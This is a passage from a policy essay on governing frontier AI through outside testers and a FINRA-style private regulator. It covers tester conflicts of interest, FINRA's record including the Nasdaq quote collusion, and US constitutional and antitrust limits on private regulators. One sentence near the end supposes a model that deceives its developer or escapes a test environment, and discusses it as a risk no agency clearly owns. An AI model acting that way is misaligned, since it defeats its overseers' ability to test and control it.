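People also move between developers and the organisations that check them. Miles Brundage was OpenAI's policy chief before he founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing and helps set standards but does no audits itself, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. His move probably brought useful knowledge of how developers work. The risk is greater when a tester's employee hopes for a job at the company being tested, which may pay far more than a nonprofit can. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for moves in both directions.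 There is little public evidence on how common such moves are or whether they affect reports.

Investors can create similar ties. Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann has invested in AIUC, and some of the agents that AIUC certifies may run on Anthropic's models. A customer comparing certificates would want to know about this investment, though it doesn't mean that AIUC favours Anthropic. A nonprofit tester's donor might also own shares in a developer. Pressure can come from ordinary shareholders too. After the financial crisis, Moody's employees testified that the agency had focused more on revenue and market share once it became a listed company.

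A rule that excluded everyone who had recently worked for a developer, or whose employer had taken a developer's money, might leave too few testers. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on frontier safety evaluation at specialised nonprofits and government-backed institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The shortage gives testers some protection, because a developer can't easily replace one that offends it. But it can also become an excuse for having no outside test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires independent evaluations only to the extent that developers can find qualified assessors.

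### What the remedies would change

The following table shows how two of the Gujarat reforms might affect the loss needed to deter a tester, using the same invented client worth $10 million. The values of d and p are illustrative.

| Arrangement | d | p | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the tester, with few checks | 0.5 | 0.1 | $50 million |
| Random assignment | 0.1 | 0.1 | $10 million |
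| Frequent re-testing | 0.5 | 0.5 | $10 million |
| Random assignment and frequent re-testing | 0.1 | 0.5 | $2 million |

Random assignment would probably not reduce d to zero for AI testers. In Gujarat an audit team could take up to 15 plants a year, so offending one plant put little of its income at risk. If there were five developers and four qualified testers, each tester would draw a given developer about once every four years. The developer could remember a harsh report, complain about the tester's competence or withhold other work. Testers also specialise. SecureBio, for example, assesses biological risks, while Apollo looks for deception. If only one or two organisations can do a particular test well, random assignment has few testers to choose from. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they seem to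 with AI developers.

Pooled fees separate the payment from the individual report. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. A developer could no longer save money by dismissing its own tester. However, the Forum's members include the companies being tested, and all of them might prefer less demanding tests. If five companies contributed equally and one left, the fund would lose a fifth of its budget. Independent directors could help, though they might have to share power with industry members, as they do on FINRA's board.

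A compulsory levy on computing would make it harder for companies to withdraw funding from the tester. If five developers together spent $100 billion a year on computing, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million, ten times what Congress gives the government's testing centre. Lawmakers would have to decide how to count computing that a developer does on its own chips, and five large payers could afford to lobby hard for a lower rate. A levy also wouldn't settle who chooses the tester. Brundage and colleagues consider levies, pools and payment by insurers but don't recommend any of them yet, because there is too little evidence of how well they work.

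With public grants, testers would not need developers' money, and Britain already funds its AI Security Institute publicly. But a tester funded by grants has a reason to please the officials who award them, and it still needs developers to give it access to their models.

Re-testing raises p, and it works best against repeated dishonesty. If a second tester checks 20% of reports at random, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰), while a tester that softens only the report on its most valuable client has a 20% chance. There are so few frontier developers that a second tester could perhaps check every major model, but it would need the same access and skills as the first. It should also be free to choose its own scope, since repeating a narrow test can't reveal what the first tester left out. Gujarat's back-checkers came from colleges outside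 the market for those audits, and universities or federally funded research centres might fill that role for AI. A second score that differs from the first would still be weaker evidence of dishonesty than a differing pollution reading, because AI models don't always answer the same way twice.

Legal liability increases L, but a nonprofit with a few dozen employees could not pay a large judgment. Requiring testers to carry insurance would make more money available to pay claims, although the insurer would then bear much of the loss. Heavy liability might also drive scarce testers out of the field or encourage them to write reports too cautious to use. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

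Withdrawing a dishonest tester's accreditation would be quicker than suing it. A tester with five clients worth $10 million each would lose $50 million, which only just matches the threshold in the original example. The accrediting body might also hesitate to expel one of the few organisations able to do the work.

### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) combines several of these remedies. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, fund their work through an opt-in industry fee and assign them to audits as a neutral intermediary. The government would oversee the auditing firms directly.

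The proposal starts from the premise that AI safety claims rely entirely on evaluations by developers or by vendors they choose. This overlooks government testing, but it describes the private market fairly well. Under the clearinghouse, a developer could no longer choose a lenient auditor, which would reduce d. An auditor that cut corners could lose its accreditation and with it all the work the clearinghouse assigns, which would increase L. Adding regular re-testing would help, since the threat of losing accreditation does little to deter auditors if dishonest reports are rarely discovered.

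Political independence is harder to secure. The Federation itself argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and it wants Congress to ensure that agencies can still meaningfully oversee private auditors. But a federal clearinghouse could come under the same political pressure as the existing testing centre, and it would control both the auditors' accreditation and their assignments. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that would inspect and discipline AI auditors. They suggest letting several governments appoint and remove its board members and funding it from varied sources. This would make it harder for one government to take control, though the US government might not accept foreign appointees overseeing tests of American models.

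The opt-in fee is probably the weakest part of the plan when there are only five large developers. If two of them stayed out, the other three would each have to pay two-thirds more to keep the same budget. The companies that expected the worst results would have the most reason to stay out, and the clearinghouse could not assign auditors to those that did.

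## How financial self-regulation works and what it has achieved

In the United States, nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a not-for-profit self-regulatory organisation (SRO). An SRO is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. FINRA works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency that can reject its rules and overturn its punishments. Several proposals for AI would copy this arrangement, so it matters how much of FINRA's record is due to the industry and how much to the SEC.

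### Members, money and the board

FINRA oversaw about 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people in 2025 (FINRA, *2025 Annual Financial Report*, 2026). Congress did not generally require firms to join a self-regulatory organization until 1983 (Washington Examiner, *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*, 2026), 44 years after FINRA's predecessor was founded.

FINRA's members provide most of its money. The largest fees depend on a firm's revenue, trading volume and number of registered staff. For 2026, FINRA budgeted operating expenses of $1,224 million, more than 100 times what Congress gives the federal AI testing centre, and expected revenue of $1,623 million (FINRA, 2026). Its board approved $150 million in rebates to members in 2025 because fees had brought in more than expected.

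Compulsory membership protects FINRA from one pressure that testers face when clients can dismiss them, because a brokerage that receives a harsh report can't take its fees to a more lenient regulator. FINRA also leaves fines out of its budget and doesn't consider them when it sets employees' pay, so its staff don't earn more by punishing innocent firms. But members can still press together for lenient treatment through FINRA's board and committees.

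FINRA says its board has 22 seats: ten for the industry, 11 for the public and one for the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with small firms choosing three, large firms three and mid-size firms one. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a brokerage, but the board itself appoints them. Scott Curtis, the chief operating officer of Raymond James, a large member firm, has chaired the board since 2025. The industry has a good deal of influence over the board, though not a majority of its seats.

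### Rules, inspections and punishments

FINRA usually consults its members before it changes a rule. If its board approves the proposal, FINRA files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and decides whether it can take effect. FINRA must also file fee changes with the SEC.

Examiners then check whether firms follow the rules. In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 examinations of firms selected by risk. That averages about one examination per member every three years, though riskier firms can expect more. FINRA also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by specific concerns, and it processed an average of 885 billion market events a day by computer to detect manipulation and other misconduct.

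The case of John Saad shows what can happen after FINRA finds a violation. In 2006 Saad, who worked for a brokerage, claimed expenses for a business trip he had not taken. His employer dismissed him, and FINRA's enforcement staff brought a complaint.

A three-person panel heard the case and barred Saad from the industry. A FINRA employee chairs such panels, and the other two members come mainly from a pool of current and former industry committee members, according to FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions*. Saad appealed to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which has industry and outside members, and then to the SEC. Both upheld the bar.

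Saad then went to a federal appeals court, which sent the case back to the SEC in 2013 and again in 2017. In 2017 one of the judges, Brett Kavanaugh, wrote that the SEC and FINRA would have to justify such bars in more detail, according to InvestmentNews' *Lawsuit questions Finra's ability to bar brokers*. The court upheld the bar in 2020, 14 years after the false claim.

Most cases end much sooner, often in a settlement. But Saad's case shows that FINRA does not have final authority over its own punishments. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Dynamics of Self Regulatory Adjudication* (2025) describes hearings at SROs as an extension of the federal agencies that supervise them. Since a 2024 ruling in a case brought by Alpine Securities, FINRA has changed its rules on expelling firms before the SEC reviews the decision.

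In 2025 FINRA barred 187 people, suspended 235 and expelled one firm. It ordered $17.1 million in restitution to investors and referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement.

### The SEC's growing authority

The SEC had a much smaller role at first, because the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely in charge of their own members. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door", loaded but preferably never used.

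In 1938 the Maloney Act extended this approach to the over-the-counter market, where dealers traded shares outside the exchanges. The dealers' new SRO, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), opened in 1939 and later became FINRA.

The government power that Douglas likened to a shotgun was difficult to use. Before 1975 the SEC could generally respond to a failing SRO only by cancelling its registration or writing its own rules, according to the SEC's 1996 report on the NASD. Cancelling the NASD's registration would have left a large market without its regulator, so the threat was hardly credible. The SEC rarely acted against SROs in this period, though in 1966 it brought proceedings to withdraw the registration of the San Francisco Mining Exchange, which had repeatedly failed to enforce the law.

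In 1975 Congress gave the SEC more practical powers. The SEC gained approval or review over more of the SROs' rules and disciplinary decisions, and it could change the rules itself. It could also censure an SRO and order it to improve without shutting it down. The SROs still did much of the daily work, but the government increasingly decided how they did it. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) calls the overall process the "federalization of self-regulation".

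### The missing prices on Nasdaq

The SEC's most important use of these powers was in the 1990s. At the time, the NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market and was its main regulator. Dealers on Nasdaq quoted two prices for each share, a "bid" at which they would buy and a higher "ask" at which they would sell. Most prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents.

Suppose the best bid for a share was $20.50 and the best ask was $20.75. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250. If one dealer raised its bid by an eighth, to $20.625, the investor would lose only $125. With many dealers competing for customers, at least one should often have been willing to raise its bid.

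In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted prices ending in an odd number of eighths, such as $20.125 or $20.625, so the gap between the best bid and the best ask was at least 25 cents. Differences in trading activity and other factors that normally affect the gap did not explain the pattern, which suggested that the dealers might be colluding.

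Newspapers reported the findings on May 26 and 27, 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-8th Quotes* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) found that on May 27, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and the average gap between bid and ask prices in those stocks fell by nearly half. Apple's dealers did the same on the next trading day. In both Apple and Microsoft, almost all the dealers for that stock changed together. It's hard to think of a change in trading costs that would explain this.

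Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, argued that the missing quotes could have a more innocent explanation: preference trading, in which brokers send customers' orders to favoured dealers whether or not those dealers quote the best price. Preference trading does weaken a dealer's reason to offer a better price, but it doesn't easily explain the sudden change in May 1994 or what the SEC learned from the dealers themselves.

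The SEC opened a formal inquiry that autumn. Its staff subpoenaed thousands of hours of recordings from traders' telephone lines and questioned traders under oath. They found that dealers followed a convention that anyone whose own bid and ask were at least 75 cents apart should quote only in quarters. Traders described this as an "ethic" or a "tradition". One with 35 years' experience told the SEC that "economically, there was no earthly good reason" for it. Some who broke the convention received harassing telephone calls or found that other dealers refused to trade with them.

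The SEC also compared Nasdaq with Instinet, a private trading system that the general public could not see. On Instinet, the same dealers used odd and even eighths about equally for the same stocks. About 85% of their Instinet quotes were better than the best prices on Nasdaq, so they were willing to offer one another better prices as long as ordinary customers didn't get them.

The Justice Department found no evidence that all the dealers had reached an express agreement. The SEC accepted this but concluded that the convention had harmed investors and restricted competition.

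### What the self-regulator knew

The NASD had known about the convention for years. At a meeting of its trading committee in June 1990, one member described the "ethic" and two others said that anyone who narrowed the gap would get phone calls about it. The committee left the matter to a trade association of dealers. In June 1992 a senior NASD executive wrote a memo about the missing quotes and the pressure on dealers, and recommended protecting those who offered better prices. Top managers received the memo but did not investigate.

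The NASD publicly denied the problem when the academic findings appeared and looked for economic research that would discredit the findings. In one earlier agreement with an outside economist, it had kept the right to stop publication for $1,000, in case the results were embarrassing.

The SEC traced much of this to the dealers' influence inside the NASD, where their representatives dominated important committees. Committees of members decided whether the staff could bring a disciplinary case, judged the case and ruled on applications from new firms. The NASD devoted substantial resources to pursuing firms that traded heavily through its automatic system for small orders, which the dealers disliked, but it was slow to act against dealers who refused to trade at the prices they had quoted. From 1991 to 1994 it brought only six formal cases over such refusals against firms that also belonged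 to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the larger firms. It brought 13 in 1995, while the SEC was investigating.

In August 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had violated the Exchange Act by failing to enforce the law and its own rules. The NASD accepted a censure without admitting or denying the findings. It committed $100 million over five years to better surveillance and enforcement and gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board. Member committees lost their power to block cases, and professional hearing officers took charge of disciplinary panels. The NASD put Nasdaq and regulation into separate subsidiaries and sold its interest in Nasdaq between 2000 and 2006. Investors separately won a class-action settlement of $1.03 billion from 37 brokerages.

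On August 29, 1996, the SEC also adopted rules that would make it harder for dealers to hide better prices. Dealers generally had to display a customer's order if its price was better than their own quote. They also had to let the public see the better prices they offered on private systems such as Instinet.

The NASD then had to adapt its rulebook. It filed a proposal on November 18, 1996, and amended it on January 9, 1997. The SEC approved part of the proposal the next day, 53 days after the original filing (SEC 1997). One part, which concerned the number of shares a dealer had to offer at its quoted price, began as a pilot and was still before the SEC in July 1998 (Federal Register 1998). In this case, the government set the main requirements, and the private body worked out the details and enforced them.

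In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. Many large brokerages had belonged to both and had to deal with two rulebooks and two sets of examiners. The merger removed this duplication, but it also left the SEC without a second private regulator to compare with the first.

### Brokers who offend again

Research on individual brokers gives a mixed picture of self-regulation. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) studied about 1.2 million people registered between 2005 and 2015, using BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database of brokers' careers and disciplinary histories. They found that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and more than 15% did at some of the largest firms. About a third of those with records had offended more than once.

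In the working-paper version, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) found that offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs, but 44% of those found work in the industry within a year. They tended to move to firms that already employed more people with misconduct records. Misconduct was also more common in counties with older and less educated residents, who may be less likely to look up an adviser's history.

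FINRA could probably have prevented some of this, because its own data helps to identify risky brokers. In *Do Investors Have Valuable Information About Brokers?*, FINRA economists Qureshi and Sokobin (2015) found that BrokerCheck records had significant power to predict harm to investors. *How Widespread and Predictable is Stock Broker Misconduct?* used more sophisticated methods and placed 75% of the brokers who later received complaints in the riskiest fifth. It called BrokerCheck "worthless in its current hobbled form" for investors, but argued that FINRA could easily improve it.

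These findings don't show that a government agency would have done better. Egan and colleagues found the same general patterns among investment advisers registered with the SEC. Their data also includes only reported misconduct, so a stricter regulator might appear to oversee a worse industry. And most advisers could be honest even though 7% have had a misconduct record.

Critics also say that FINRA punishes large firms too lightly. Its fines totaled $77.6 million in 2025, while its member firms' combined revenue was $776.8 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*. That is about one cent for every $100 of revenue. The ratio alone is weak evidence, since most firms did nothing that called for a fine. But *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, thought some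 large brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply properly. It also cites a consulting firm's finding that FINRA labeled no firms "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so for high-risk firms, though the consultants thought at least 13 qualified.

FINRA's disciplinary actions fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, according to a count by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland reported in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). FINRA's staff also fell during 2025, from about 4,200 to 3,700, largely through voluntary buyouts. Fewer cases could mean better behaviour, but total fines rose in the same year, and it's difficult to tell from these figures alone whether behaviour improved.

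### Madoff and Stanford

FINRA and the SEC both missed two of the largest frauds in American history. In one, Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran a fraudulent investment business from the same firm as his brokerage, which the NASD and then FINRA oversaw. The fraud collapsed in December 2008, when his clients' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. FINRA argued that it had no authority over investment advice, where the fraud took place. The SEC did have that authority and had received repeated warnings since 1992, but its inspector general concluded that it had never investigated them competently.

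FINRA had less excuse in the case of Allen Stanford, whose brokerage was a member. His brokers helped sell about $7 billion in fraudulent certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. A 2009 review for FINRA's board found that the organisation had received warnings from several sources between 2003 and 2005 but missed opportunities to investigate. One reason was uncertainty over whether the certificates counted as securities under US law. SEC examiners in Texas had suspected Stanford of running a Ponzi scheme since 1997, but the agency did not stop him until 2009.

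These cases count seriously against FINRA, and at least as much against the SEC. Having two regulators did not help much when each had a reason to treat the problem as someone else's, or when the SEC, the stronger of the two, failed to follow up its own suspicions.

### Capacity and the power to override

The main practical defence of FINRA is that the government could not easily do as much. The SEC examines no more than about 15% of investment advisers a year, while FINRA's 970 risk-based examinations in 2025 were equivalent to about 30% of its member firms. The comparison is rough because the examinations may differ in depth. FINRA can also hire without waiting for Congress to approve a budget, and it tries to match salaries in the wider market. Pay and benefits cost it roughly $260,000 per employee in 2024.

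These advantages come largely from how FINRA is funded. Congress could let a public agency charge the industry directly, as it does with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks and covers its costs with fees on them. A private body has a clearer advantage in expertise, because people who work in the industry know how a rule will operate and where firms are likely to cheat. But the NASD's committees had that knowledge in 1990 and used it to protect the dealers.

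Outside pressure changed the NASD's behaviour. Academics found the pattern in recorded quotes, newspapers publicised it, investors sued and the SEC obtained the recordings. The SEC could then order reforms that the dealers would probably never have accepted voluntarily. American securities self-regulation has had a government supervisor since 1934, and the most convincing improvements came after that supervisor gained usable powers. FINRA's record is therefore good evidence that self-regulation works under an agency that can override it, but very weak evidence that it works alone.

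### Thousands of brokerages and a few AI developers

Like UL, FINRA can do without any one customer. The number of US brokerages has fallen from the roughly 8,500 that the SEC supervised in 1996 to 3,200 today, but expelling one still hardly affects investors' choice of broker. Expelling one of five frontier developers could remove a model that hospitals and banks depend on, so the regulator would face great pressure to find another solution.

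Small brokerages also partly offset the influence of large ones. They have their own seats on FINRA's board, and rules that suit a Wall Street bank may be expensive for a firm with ten employees. An AI body limited to frontier developers would have no such group unless its founders gave seats to smaller companies or customers. It would also struggle to find impartial disciplinary panels. FINRA can usually find two industry panellists with no stake in a case, but any panellist from another frontier developer would be judging a direct competitor.

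A large membership isn't enough to prevent capture, though. At the end of 1995, 512 firms were making markets on Nasdaq, yet the convention had survived for years because the dealers in each stock could see one another's quotes and punish anyone who departed from it. The average stock had 11 dealers, about twice the number of large American frontier developers.

FINRA's size helps it most with detection, because it can compare thousands of firms and hundreds of thousands of careers to learn which warning signs usually come before harm. An AI regulator with five members would have too few cases to do this, so it would need to inspect each developer much more closely. The developers would also know exactly who was complaining about them.

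## What US law lets a private body do

FINRA can demand a broker's records and bar the broker from working for its member firms because federal law backs its authority and the SEC supervises its use. A new private AI body would begin without such powers. Developers could grant it some by contract, within the limits of antitrust law, but to impose much on an unwilling developer, it would need a statute and a government agency with the final say.

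### From publishing a test to blocking a release

The legal basis depends on what the body does and whether the developer consents:

| Act | If the developer agrees | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a test and its results | A contract can provide early or deeper access | Free speech protects publication, but the tester must respect terms of use and trade secrets |
| Certify a model | A contract sets the conditions for using the mark | The body can withhold its mark but can't stop the sale |
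| Demand records | A contract can require them | A statute, with an agency supervising the demand |
| Fine the developer | A membership agreement can allow it | A statute, with an agency able to review the fine |
| Block a release | A contract can require the developer to wait, with antitrust risk if rivals take part | A statute, and preferably a decision by the agency itself |

Sports leagues fine their clubs under membership agreements, and an AI body could fine developers the same way. But a developer that could resign without losing customers might leave rather than pay. If Congress made membership a condition of selling frontier models, developers could no longer resign and keep selling them, and the body's decisions would start to resemble government orders.

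Even a voluntary certificate comes with legal duties. The owner of a registered certification mark can lose the registration if it makes or sells the certified goods, or if it refuses to certify goods that meet its standard. A group of AI developers would therefore need a separate organisation to own the mark, and that organisation would have to certify a rival whose model met the standard.

### Private nondelegation

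The main constitutional limit on compulsory schemes is the private nondelegation doctrine. It bars the federal government from giving its power to private bodies without supervising them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine's basic rules to two disputes over coal.

Under a 1935 law, the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal could agree on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, and other producers then had to follow the agreement. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). It objected that Congress had given some companies power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs.

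Congress tried again with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld the law because the commission set the prices. An AI law that let three large developers set release rules for everyone else would resemble the law in *Carter Coal*, while one that only let them propose rules to the Commerce Department would be closer to *Sunshine Anthracite*.

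The Court applied the same reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telephone companies to subsidise service for people who might otherwise go without it. A private nonprofit estimates the programme's costs and the companies' revenues, and the FCC uses the estimates to set each company's contribution. Challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the nonprofit's figures. The Court found it sufficient that the figures could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

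This helps a private AI body that proposes rules, since a busy agency apparently doesn't have to repeat all the body's work. But the FCC's nonprofit made no policy and, in the Court's view, was "just doing arithmetic", while deciding how much hacking ability is too dangerous takes much more judgment.

### The horseracing cases

The most relevant current dispute concerns the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation. In 2020 Congress gave it the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. Five of its nine board members come from outside the industry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises it under a scheme modelled on securities regulation.

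At first the FTC had to approve any Authority rule that was consistent with the law, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's choice. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled this arrangement unconstitutional in 2022. Congress then gave the FTC power to cancel, add to or change the Authority's rules, and courts have since upheld the rulemaking part of the law.

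They disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate people, demand their records, search their premises, fine them and sue them. Someone it punishes can ask an FTC judge to consider the case afresh, and the commissioners may then do the same. But the punishment takes effect immediately unless the judge or the FTC suspends it.

The Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, held in December 2025 that this supervision was enough for the law to survive a challenge to its whole enforcement scheme. It noted that the FTC could also write rules restricting investigations or requiring the Authority to ask permission first.

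The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on June 11, 2026. Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, wrote for the court that FTC review at the end comes too late. He imagined a city where private car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and issue tickets while the police only review the fines, and said most people would think the enthusiasts were enforcing the law. A horse owner who settles might never get a decision from the FTC, and the law gave the FTC no role in the Authority's lawsuits. The court also rejected the argument that the FTC could fix these problems with new rules, because an agency can't rewrite the division of powers that Congress chose.

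The Trump administration disagrees. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, give the example of a jockey who strikes a horse too often. The Authority could decide the case by watching a video of the race, and the FTC could then watch the same video and decide for itself. They argue that the Authority would then, in effect, have only made a recommendation.

The example works well for a jockey but less well for an AI developer. If a private body searched a developer's records and delayed a release for three months, the agency could reverse the decision but couldn't undo the delay.

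Petitions from both cases were pending at the Supreme Court in September 2026, and the administration had asked the justices to take the Fifth Circuit case. The Court temporarily blocked an earlier version of the Fifth Circuit's ruling in October 2024, according to Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket*, but that is weak evidence of how it will finally decide.

### How much supervision is enough

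FINRA seems more likely than the Horseracing Authority to survive a constitutional challenge. Duncan noted that the SEC can investigate brokers itself, take over enforcement of FINRA's rules, remove FINRA's directors for cause and end its regulatory role. But he expressed no opinion on whether FINRA is constitutional, and he observed that the older decisions upholding similar bodies mostly concerned rulemaking.

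In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the appeals court in Washington, DC, concluded that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track process to expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Expulsion is the harshest penalty, and it could destroy the firm's business while it waited for a review. The court did not stop the rest of FINRA's proceeding, and because it ruled at a preliminary stage, it did not decide whether FINRA is constitutional overall.

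An AI statute could probably satisfy even the Fifth Circuit if the supervising agency had to approve the private body's rules and could change them, stop an investigation, take over a case and review every penalty anew. It would be safest for the private body to recommend subpoenas and blocked releases and for the agency to order them. A law that provided only for appeals after the private body had acted would be legally risky until the Supreme Court resolves the horseracing dispute.

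### Frazier's dilemma

Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks these safeguards threaten the main reason for using a private body, because more supervision brings the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. But with too little supervision, he argues, the body exercises public power without being accountable to the public.

A developer could have a newer model on sale by the time an agency approved a test. The FTC has 60 days to decide on a proposed horseracing rule, and the SEC took almost as long to approve part of the NASD's rule changes after the 1996 reforms.

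But the dilemma is less severe for tests than for penalties. *Consumers' Research* requires the agency to make the final decision, but doesn't require it to take months. An agency could approve the threshold for unacceptable risk and the method for choosing hacking tasks, then let the private body change the tasks every few weeks. A developer might argue that a harder set of tasks amounts to a new rule because it changes which models can be sold. To reduce that legal risk, the agency could have ten days to reject each new set.

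Government orders can also be fast. In June the Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models without a private body or a long rulemaking. Fair hearings are the slow part, and a private regulator that could block a product worth billions of dollars would need to provide them too.

### Several bodies instead of one

Frazier proposes dividing the work between several private "mini-FINRAs", each overseen by an agency with expertise in its subject. The body for cyber risks might answer to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and the one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The Commerce Department's testing centre would decide which models were covered and set minimum requirements for all evaluators.

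He would also divide the work by how coercive it is. Private organisations could do research, write standards, and run tests and audits. They might also issue provisional certificates or recommend repairs under public criteria. Orders to disclose records, pay fines or suspend a release would come from an agency, or take effect only after a prompt and independent agency review. Congress would set deadlines for these reviews and could let a developer release its model with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

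Separating coercive powers from the rest of the work addresses most of the constitutional problem. A small cyber body that could fine developers without CISA's involvement would have the same legal problem as a large body that covered every risk. Dividing the work by subject could bring in more expertise, but frontier models are general-purpose, so each new model might have to go through several bodies. If there were four and each finished on time in 90% of cases, all four would finish on time in only 66%, assuming their delays were unrelated.

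Some risks also do not clearly belong to any agency. A model that deceives its developer or escapes from a test environment might not count as a biological danger, or as a cyber danger until it attacks someone. As in the Madoff and Stanford cases, each regulator might leave the problem to another. The Commerce centre could cover such gaps, but it would need a larger budget.

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) prefers a single private body under a new supervisor in the Commerce Department, built around the centre's model testers. He considers committees of several agencies cumbersome. A single body would probably suit the small number of frontier developers and qualified testers better, provided it adopted Frazier's limits on coercion.

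### The objection from the Appointments Clause

The Washington Legal Foundation, a legal group that favours free markets, argues that there can't be a FINRA for AI because FINRA itself is unconstitutional (Morgan 2026, *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*). Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president must appoint senior federal officers with the Senate's consent, while Congress can let the president, courts or department heads appoint junior ones. FINRA enforces federal law, but its examiners and rule-writers aren't appointed in any of these ways. The foundation made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

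The objection works only if FINRA's staff count as federal officers. Courts usually first ask whether the organisation is part of the government. In a 1995 case about Amtrak, the passenger railway, the Supreme Court considered whether the government had created the corporation by special law, for governmental purposes, and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors.

The Fifth Circuit used that test in the same 2026 decision in which it struck down the Horseracing Authority's enforcement powers. It found the Authority private, so the Appointments Clause did not apply. The Authority's founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the law, and it chooses its own directors. FINRA is also a Delaware nonprofit whose directors the government doesn't appoint, so Morgan's argument would probably fail in the Fifth Circuit. The argument has some support from the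 Justice Department, which wrote in a 2007 opinion that the clause can apply to private people with significant and continuing government authority. Duncan replied that only the Supreme Court could replace its own test with that approach.

Still, the objection shows why Congress can't solve the nondelegation problem simply by adding more government control. If a federal agency appointed the directors of an AI body, set its mission and ran its daily work, a court might well treat the body as part of the government. Thomas tries to avoid this by letting the supervisor veto board candidates but not appoint or remove directors. Frazier's division of powers would also help, because if a properly appointed official had to approve every coercive order, the private staff would look more like advisers than officers.

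### When competitors agree on release conditions

A purely voluntary body avoids most of these constitutional problems, but its members could face antitrust claims. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a business that suffers losses from one can sue for three times its damages.

Suppose five developers agree not to release any model that completes more than 20 of 50 hacking tasks. The agreement might protect hospitals, but each developer would also no longer have to worry that a rival will release a more capable model first, and customers would lose some of the benefits of that competition. A court would probably consider the agreement's likely effects on competition and whether a narrower one could have achieved the same result.

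Good intentions are not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that it had to ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe structures. The Court would not accept an argument that competition itself was undesirable. AI developers who argued that racing one another was dangerous might fail for the same reason, even if they were right.

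The safest arrangement is for a private body to publish its results and let each developer decide for itself. Joint pressure on companies that fail a test is riskier. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a maker of gas burners alleged that an industry association had unfairly refused to approve its product and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the case proceed. A start-up might have a similar complaint if an AI standards body denied it a certificate and the large cloud companies agreed not to host its model.

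### How incumbents can steer a standard

Two Supreme Court cases show how established companies have used standards against new products. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) involved devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water ran low. McDonnell & Miller, the dominant manufacturer, faced competition from Hydrolevel, whose device included a time delay.

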